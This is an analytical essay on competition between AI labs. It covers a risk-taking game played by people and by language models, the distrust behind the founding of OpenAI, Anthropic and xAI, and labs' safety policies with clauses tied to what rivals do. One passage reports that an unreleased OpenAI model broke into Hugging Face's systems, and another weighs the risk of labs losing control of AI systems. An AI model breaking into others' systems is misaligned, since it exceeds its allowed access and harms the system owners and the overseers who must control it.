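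The rules help explain the first result. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. So even in the most dangerous version, a little cheating greatly raised a player's expected score, unless the opponent noticed and responded.

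In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high. This pattern fits players whose restraint depends on their opponent's, but it could reflect either fear or retaliation.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without that control). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also left out the main feature of the theoretical models, a disaster that harms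 everyone. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so players had no reason to fear an opponent's carelessness.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the opponent's last move only weakly predicted its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe much less often than people did, yet the opponent's last move predicted its choices about as strongly as it predicted people's.

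Adding competitors did not have the steady effect that the theoretical models would suggest. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition. Instructions had a much larger effect: among the models given a full range of descriptions of a company executive's attitude to risk, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

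Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, could follow the game. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when working out how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. A model with those gaps can produce a plausible series of moves without weighing the risks the game is supposed to represent.

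## How distrust founded rival labs, and how they react to one another

Three of Google's main AI competitors grew largely out of distrust. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build AGI. In 2015 a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI because they did not want Google to build AGI first. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leaders founded Anthropic. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a struggle for control, and started xAI in 2023.

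OpenAI's founding is the best documented among the rival labs, because Musk sued the company in 2024 and the founders' emails, text messages and private notes became court exhibits. In 2015 the founders were writing only to one another, without the investors and regulators that lab leaders have to consider when they explain their motives in public.

### Someone other than Google

Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

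Unlike the British officer who wrote about the Persian railway in 1903, Altman considered what would happen if neither side went ahead, but he dismissed the possibility in a sentence. It was then hard to avoid the conclusion that he should compete, because a lab that is sure its rival will go ahead regardless may do better to join a race it would never have started.

A month later he sent Musk a plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He also had a letter calling for regulation, but suggested holding it back until the lab was under way. Musk agreed to everything. A security seeker might well want a lab running before asking for rules, so as to be taken seriously, but so would someone who wanted a say in rules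 that would bind his competitors.

Musk's own fear centred on Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported his claim that OpenAI would not exist if Page had not called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Musk said this while suing a competitor, but he had sounded just as alarmed in private emails ten years earlier. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

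The spiral began on the day OpenAI launched. On 11 December 2015 Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new lab. He asked to raise all their salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the next day the founders raised them by $100,000. By February Musk wanted to raise pay further, arguing that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Nobody in these exchanges proposed asking DeepMind what it intended. Musk's preference for overestimating competitors resembles the reasoning of governments that arm against the worst a neighbour might do.

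OpenAI did offer nervous outsiders some reassurance by publishing its research, since a lab that gives away its results is poorly placed to dominate anyone. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, replied to the founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Openness was therefore a weak signal to rivals, because the founders benefited from it at first and planned to give it up at about the point where it would start to put them at a disadvantage.

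### Who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed that progress depended on computing power and that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to buy it. Musk also saw a new rival in China. When its government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation with a philanthropic purpose, though the founders disagreed over who would run it.

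Musk wanted more than half of the equity. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. According to notes that Musk's associate Shivon Zilis took in August, Sutskever and Brockman's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that year that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. If so, his refusal was some evidence that he did not plan to give up control, since someone who did would have lost little by signing. By OpenAI's account, Musk explained that he had been burned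 in the past by not having full control.

On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought he might change his mind once the company was succeeding, when nobody would be able to stop him.

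Musk had sought control at least partly to keep AGI out of one man's hands, and his colleagues now saw him as another man to keep it from. The episode was a small security dilemma among people who had worked together for two years and said they wanted the same thing.

In his email, Sutskever also told Altman that he and Brockman could not fully trust Altman's judgement, did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. He admitted that he and Brockman had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions, and had neglected the question of control because their equity seemed good enough. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

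Musk stayed on the board for another five months. OpenAI says he tried to persuade the others to merge it into Tesla, his car company, and seemed likely to build a competitor there whatever they did. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record a wish to have Musk out and a fear of what would follow if he started a rival. On 31 January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, advised him that a lab that could not compete but kept publishing might make things worse by helping Google for free. Musk agreed with him that only Tesla's money offered any hope of a counterweight to Google, and left the board in February.

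### The promise to stop and assist

Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that got close to AGI first. It said it was concerned that late-stage development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The details would be worked out in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman had sent Musk a draft the week before, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

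The idea that a lab that is behind should stop and send its researchers to help the leader is sensible. A careful lab with a year's lead might want to spend six months of it on safety, but it will hesitate if it thinks the lab behind will use that time to overtake it. If that lab is helping instead, the leader can take its time.

However, no rival could count on this promise, because it covers only a project that is in front. A lab that had slowed down for safety and fallen behind would get nothing from it, so in the games the promise hardly changes S, the payoff from holding back alone. The promise also didn't slow OpenAI down in the meantime, since the same Charter committed OpenAI to staying on the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

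The trigger in OpenAI's Charter is also close to unusable. Nobody can measure a lab's chance of building AGI within two years, and the leading lab would have to show a competitor its most valuable secrets to argue that its chance was better than even. If two labs reached that point together, the Charter gives no way to choose between them. OpenAI would also decide whether a project was value-aligned, and people at these labs have repeatedly concluded that the last group they worked with was not.

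The promise had some legal support for a while. When OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment, it had investors and employees sign agreements putting the duty to the Charter before their own financial stake. It also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. Investors would therefore have struggled to stop OpenAI from keeping the promise. But competitors had no way to enforce it, and it would have applied just when breaking it was most profitable.

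In April 2026, Altman set out a new list in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It omits the Charter's promise to stop competing, as Euronews (2026) pointed out after comparing the two documents. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not specify when or on what terms. He neither repeated nor withdrew the promise to stop competing, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months later. To judge whether the promise still holds, rivals have only his assurance that OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change.

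### The next labs, and the trial

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020 and then founded Anthropic with other former colleagues. OpenAI was unlikely to find a closer match for the safety-conscious project described in its Charter. Anthropic's founders took the possibility of an AI catastrophe more seriously than they thought Altman did, and they had stopped trusting him. Dario thought Altman had not been fully open about a deal with Microsoft and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

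The two labs once discussed a merger, though no forecast about AGI prompted it. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and asked Amodei to replace him. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that Amodei quickly turned down the job. Sutskever, who was on the board, later testified that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea of a merger, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The labs did not merge, and in 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that autumn, it asked investors not to back Anthropic, xAI or Safe Superintelligence, all founded by former OpenAI leaders, or the AI search company Perplexity. The request wasn't binding, and one large investor told The Information that it would not stop them.

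In March 2023, Musk started xAI and signed an open letter that called on all labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. A security seeker could consistently do both, asking everyone to stop while preparing for the likely case that nobody would. But a greedy actor starting from behind would also have wanted a pause, to give his new company time to catch up.

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit opened in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion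 lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explained that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure. The outcome therefore doesn't settle what anyone's motives were, and the testimony is more useful evidence of them.

Much of the testimony damaged the person who gave it. Musk argued that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Brockman had to explain a September 2017 diary entry in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same entry, which Fortune (2026) quoted from a court order, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". His stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s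 Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). OpenAI replies that Musk's lawyers picked lines out of context, and the longer extracts it published do show Brockman and Sutskever still willing to work within the nonprofit if it could raise enough money.

Altman argued in his defence that only a for-profit structure could pay for safe and powerful AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also reports him saying that Musk wanted both to profit from OpenAI and to control it. Each man described himself as afraid and the other as greedy. Both had reason to do so, because a jury was listening and two companies were about to sell shares to the public.

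### Code reds

The labs' reactions to one another's products offer evidence of their motives that depends less on what anyone says. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within three weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A chatbot that could answer questions directly was a threat to Google's search engine and to the advertising beside its results, on which the company depended. Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public partly because it was worried about errors and its reputation. It announced a public version, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

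Before ChatGPT, Google had come closer than any other lab in this history to visibly holding back, and OpenAI did not reciprocate. That counts against OpenAI on the first test, but not heavily, because Google never presented its caution as a slowdown and continued its research. OpenAI therefore had little reason to see that caution as an offer of mutual restraint.

Three years later the positions reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and at the start of December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. He told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. A company would take these steps because it feared losing users, not because it feared that a careless rival was about to build AGI.

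In both code reds the immediate worry was about business, and two labs with no fear of catastrophe would have behaved in much the same way. Altman could reply that users pay for the research, so a lab that loses them will soon have no influence over how AGI turns out. This may be true, but a lab could use the same argument to justify almost any commercial decision, so it doesn't help an outsider tell whether the lab is acting out of fear of catastrophe or for profit.

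### What Altman and Amodei think of each other

In early 2026 the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic became personal. Shortly after OpenAI said it would test advertising in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots interrupted intimate advice to sell things. Altman called the commercials dishonest, since OpenAI had promised not to place advertisements that way. He also called Anthropic authoritarian and accused it of wanting to control what people do with AI. Two weeks later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the Indian prime minister had the executives on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, raised separate fists. The photograph was widely shared, but it is weak evidence of anything, and Altman said afterwards that he had been confused about what to do. His accusation about control matters more, because OpenAI's founders had once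 made the same accusation against Hassabis and then against Musk.

The stakes were higher in the Pentagon dispute at the end of February. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that restricted the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that just afterwards, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in talks with the Pentagon on its own deal, with essentially the same limits Anthropic had asked for.

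Altman publicly defended Anthropic. He called the government's treatment of it "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. But in a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed much of OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone.

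Anthropic's refusal was a good signal by the second test, because it was public and lost the company a very large customer, which a lab that cared only about revenue would have been reluctant to give up. Altman gave up much less by offering his support, because OpenAI was gaining the business that Anthropic had lost. He may have been sincere. From Amodei's position, though, his company had held out alone and a competitor had profited, which is the outcome a player in the stag hunt fears most.

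Amodei worked at OpenAI for more than four years, much of that time under Altman, and Musk and Altman co-founded the lab. Their distrust is hard to attribute to a lack of information. It may be mistaken, or made worse by wounded pride, but it comes from experience, and a few friendly gestures are unlikely to change it.

### Fear, gain and the question of control

The best evidence that fear motivated the founders is what they gave up when there was little to gain. Musk put $38 million into a nonprofit in which he held no shares. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers about $300,000 a year including bonus, and one who was earning $800,000 at Facebook was close to accepting. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they would happily give up equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, if that was what it took to work with him.

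The evidence that founders were motivated by personal gain comes mostly from moments when they had to share power. Musk would fund OpenAI only on his terms, and both he and Altman wanted to be chief executive. John Schulman, another OpenAI founder, joined an existing lab, Anthropic, in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. But Musk, the Amodeis and Sutskever started new labs, where they held large stakes and the top jobs, although joining an existing competitor would have left fewer labs in the race. Founders can always answer that no existing lab was safe enough, and some of them probably believed it.

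Fear explains the founding of OpenAI better than the pursuit of gain does, and it probably explains much of the founding of Anthropic. The case that fear led to the founding of xAI is weaker. Once the labs had products to defend, they responded to one another mostly in pursuit of gain.

Even where the founders' fear was real, slowing down together would only partly have relieved it. They feared an accident, but they were at least as afraid of a particular person ending up in charge, and a joint slowdown doesn't settle who that will be. To someone with this fear, mutual restraint is worth much more if it comes with an assurance about control. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that he and his co-founders thought no one person should control AGI. OpenAI's safeguard was a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss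 the chief executive. The board used that power once, in November 2023, and Altman was back in the job within five days.

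## Voluntary commitments and safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The labs have made public promises about when they will slow down. Most of the large ones now publish a safety policy that lists the model abilities they would consider dangerous and what they would do if they found them. A competitor that believed such a promise would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written policies that take account of how careful their competitors are, and Anthropic made this the basis of its revised policy in February 2026.

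### How an if-then promise works

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) called the basic idea a conditional, or if-then, commitment. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have specified safeguards ready. The company makes this decision before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect.

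The March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection, so Anthropic had to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science education make a chemical or biological weapon. A model that reaches it needs ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers) and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic switched these on in May 2025.

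OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be. Google DeepMind uses similar thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels.

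The pause matters most to a competitor. Safeguards cost money, but a pause can put a lab behind its rivals, so a lab that expected the leader to stop at a known point could be more patient itself. However, each lab decides whether its own model has reached that point, and the evidence is often unclear. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such studies finish.

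The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to check too closely whether a model had crossed a high threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring that it had would have brought very expensive safeguards or a pause. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decision.

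### The clauses about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

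Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some protections help society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If those models are equally capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This passage sets no minimum standard and doesn't require Google to be more careful than the least careful developer. Google had earlier warned that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it has since removed that sentence.

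Anthropic's policy changed the most. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

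Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns the stricter future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

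Anthropic can still pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so. In practice, the new promise differs from the old one when a lab doesn't know how careful its competitors are.

| What the lab knows about its rivals | Anthropic, late 2024 to early 2026 | Anthropic since 2026, without a significant lead | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Keeps its own | Matches them, delaying if necessary | Keeps its own |
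| It can't tell | Keeps its own | No promise to delay | Keeps its own |
| One lacks comparable safeguards | May lower its own | No promise to delay | May lower its own, but must stay above that rival |

The situation in the middle row will probably be the most common. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

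### What happens when one lab defects

A clause that lets a lab race if its rival does protects the lab that signs it. In the stag hunt with payoffs from 0 to 4, a lab that had promised to hold back unconditionally would get 0 if its rival raced. With the clause, it could start racing once it found out, and would get closer to the 2 that each lab gets when both race. If it could respond at once and get the full 2, its trust threshold would fall to zero, so it could sign without trusting its rival.

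Signing a safety commitment that depends on what rivals do is a poor signal of a lab's intentions. A greedy lab would lose by signing only if it had to keep its word when everyone else was careful, and a lab that judges both its own models and its rivals' conduct can usually find a reason not to.

The clause also makes every promise depend on the least careful developer. Suppose twelve labs have such a clause and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that none of the other eleven gives a particular lab an excuse to invoke the clause is 0.95¹¹, or 57 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is 31 percent. Developers that never published a policy can also provide that excuse.

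How much harm a lab does by relaxing its safeguards because a rival lacks them depends on the danger. Someone whom one lab refuses to help with a weapon can go to a lab that will help, so a second unprotected model may add little risk. But each lab that could lose control of a system adds to the total risk. If two labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Google DeepMind's policy partly follows this distinction. It lists other developers' protections among the factors it considers when judging misuse, but not among those for models that can automate AI research. In both cases, it may compare its security against theft with that of other developers. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its risk areas, including self-improvement. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out its worst uses, if OpenAI applies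 that condition strictly.

An outsider can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but can't easily check a lab's internal security or its unreleased models. A lab can therefore loosen its safeguards because it has misjudged a competitor's, and the competitor may then treat this as a defection and loosen its own. OpenAI promises that if it loosens its safeguards in this way, it will share information showing that they are still stronger than the other developer's. That would help competitors check OpenAI's new safeguards, but not whether OpenAI had judged the other developer correctly.

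Anthropic has promised to delay for safety when it has a significant lead, and to stop waiting once the lead has gone. This is roughly the reverse of Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which a firm that cares only about profit may slow down with a small lead but not with a large one. Keeping the promise would be a costly signal that Anthropic cares about more than profit, since a purely commercial lab would not do it. However, the promise gives the lab behind no reason to slow down, because the delay ends as soon as that lab has nearly caught up.

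### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic described something close to a textbook stag hunt. It argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and to safeguards that no company could build alone. A RAND report had found that security that could stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

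Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected competitors to race past a pause, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Other labs now have a little less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, and this is how a spiral can start even between labs that would all prefer restraint.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought that under the old promise, releasing a badly protected model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risk serious. They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that the change had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

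In return, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover models it uses only internally if they add significant risk. These reports may be more useful to rivals than a promise Anthropic could revise at any time, because restraint is easier to sustain when firms find out sooner what their competitors are doing. But unless Anthropic issues an update between reports, the latest information may be seven months old, since a report can describe the company as it was 30 days before publication and the next may not appear for six months. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, since only some reports need outside review.

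### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its policy for the first time. It was developing a model called Astra when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls.

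OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The extra monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

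OpenAI accepted a real delay and did not use its clause about rivals to avoid it. On the first test, this is better evidence of fear than anything in the policy. However, OpenAI may have feared another accident, and a company worried only about lawsuits and customers might also have stopped after breaking into someone else's systems. The signal to competitors was mixed, since OpenAI told them about the two-week pause only afterwards, but they knew the largest run was on hold at least ten days before it resumed.

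Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is harder to judge. The rule was to halt development until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI continued some development under stricter controls while it wrote them. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework for this.

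### Promises to governments

Labs have also made promises to governments, with no explicit exception for what competitors do. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed at the White House to eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

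In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

The eleven companies with those zeros may still have protected their models, since a firm with good security may not want to describe it to potential thieves. But security that competitors can't see is of little use to them in deciding whether to show restraint. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because some would have tested their models anyway.

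In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is a shared promise to stop, which makes it stronger than OpenAI's or Anthropic's current policy.

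*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, all of them among the twenty signatories. Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. Eight of the twenty signatories were not on the list, even though publishing a policy was the easiest promise to check and among the easiest to keep.

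### Less time for testing

Evidence about testing comes mostly from journalists and from the publication dates of labs' safety reports. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the company's May launch date. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied cutting corners.

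The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made it more efficient, which may partly explain the shorter testing. In its framework from the same month, the company said it relied on automated tests because it was releasing models more often, with slower, deeper studies from time to time to check those tests.

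Other labs released models before their safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first, short safety document about three weeks after that, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month.

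Anthropic's lapses were smaller, and the company disclosed them itself. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy's history page that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that three months had led to rushed work. The argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a lab can revise a promise it finds inconvenient.

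None of these cases proves that competition caused the haste. GPT-4o comes closest, because of its launch date and because employees described the pressure to meet it. Competition could explain the others too, but so could disorganisation or a belief that the new model was not very dangerous.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders had a more hopeful theory of how competition affects safety, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In this theory, a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors copy it because it helps the lab win recruits, customers and good press. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing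 this from a few candidates.

This mechanism doesn't require the labs to trust one another. A lab that cuts corners while others are careful loses researchers and customers, so it gains less by doing so. However, Amodei's evidence comes mainly from his own experience of hiring, and candidates can reward only what they can see. He also recognises that a leading lab does more to raise other labs' standards, but that staying in the lead speeds up the race.

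The dates partly support him. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates Google's first version to May 2024 and calls Google DeepMind the third frontier company to adopt such a policy. But governments were also asking for these policies. The British government asked the leading labs to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Google's framework appeared a few days before the Seoul summit, and several other companies published theirs around the Paris deadline. Government deadlines explain that timing at least as well as competition for talent does.

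The contents of the policies are better evidence of imitation. OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic says some companies have adopted classifiers similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since legally required frontier developers to have such policies, and California can fine a large developer that violates its own policy.

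Labs have also weakened their policies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, although Google DeepMind still tracks harmful manipulation. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

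Williams and Freund worried that other labs would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic's two main competitors did not clearly do so in the months that followed. In April Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds to catch some risks earlier, and OpenAI tightened its training rules after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI was reacting to an accident, so its stricter rules are weak evidence for the race to the top.

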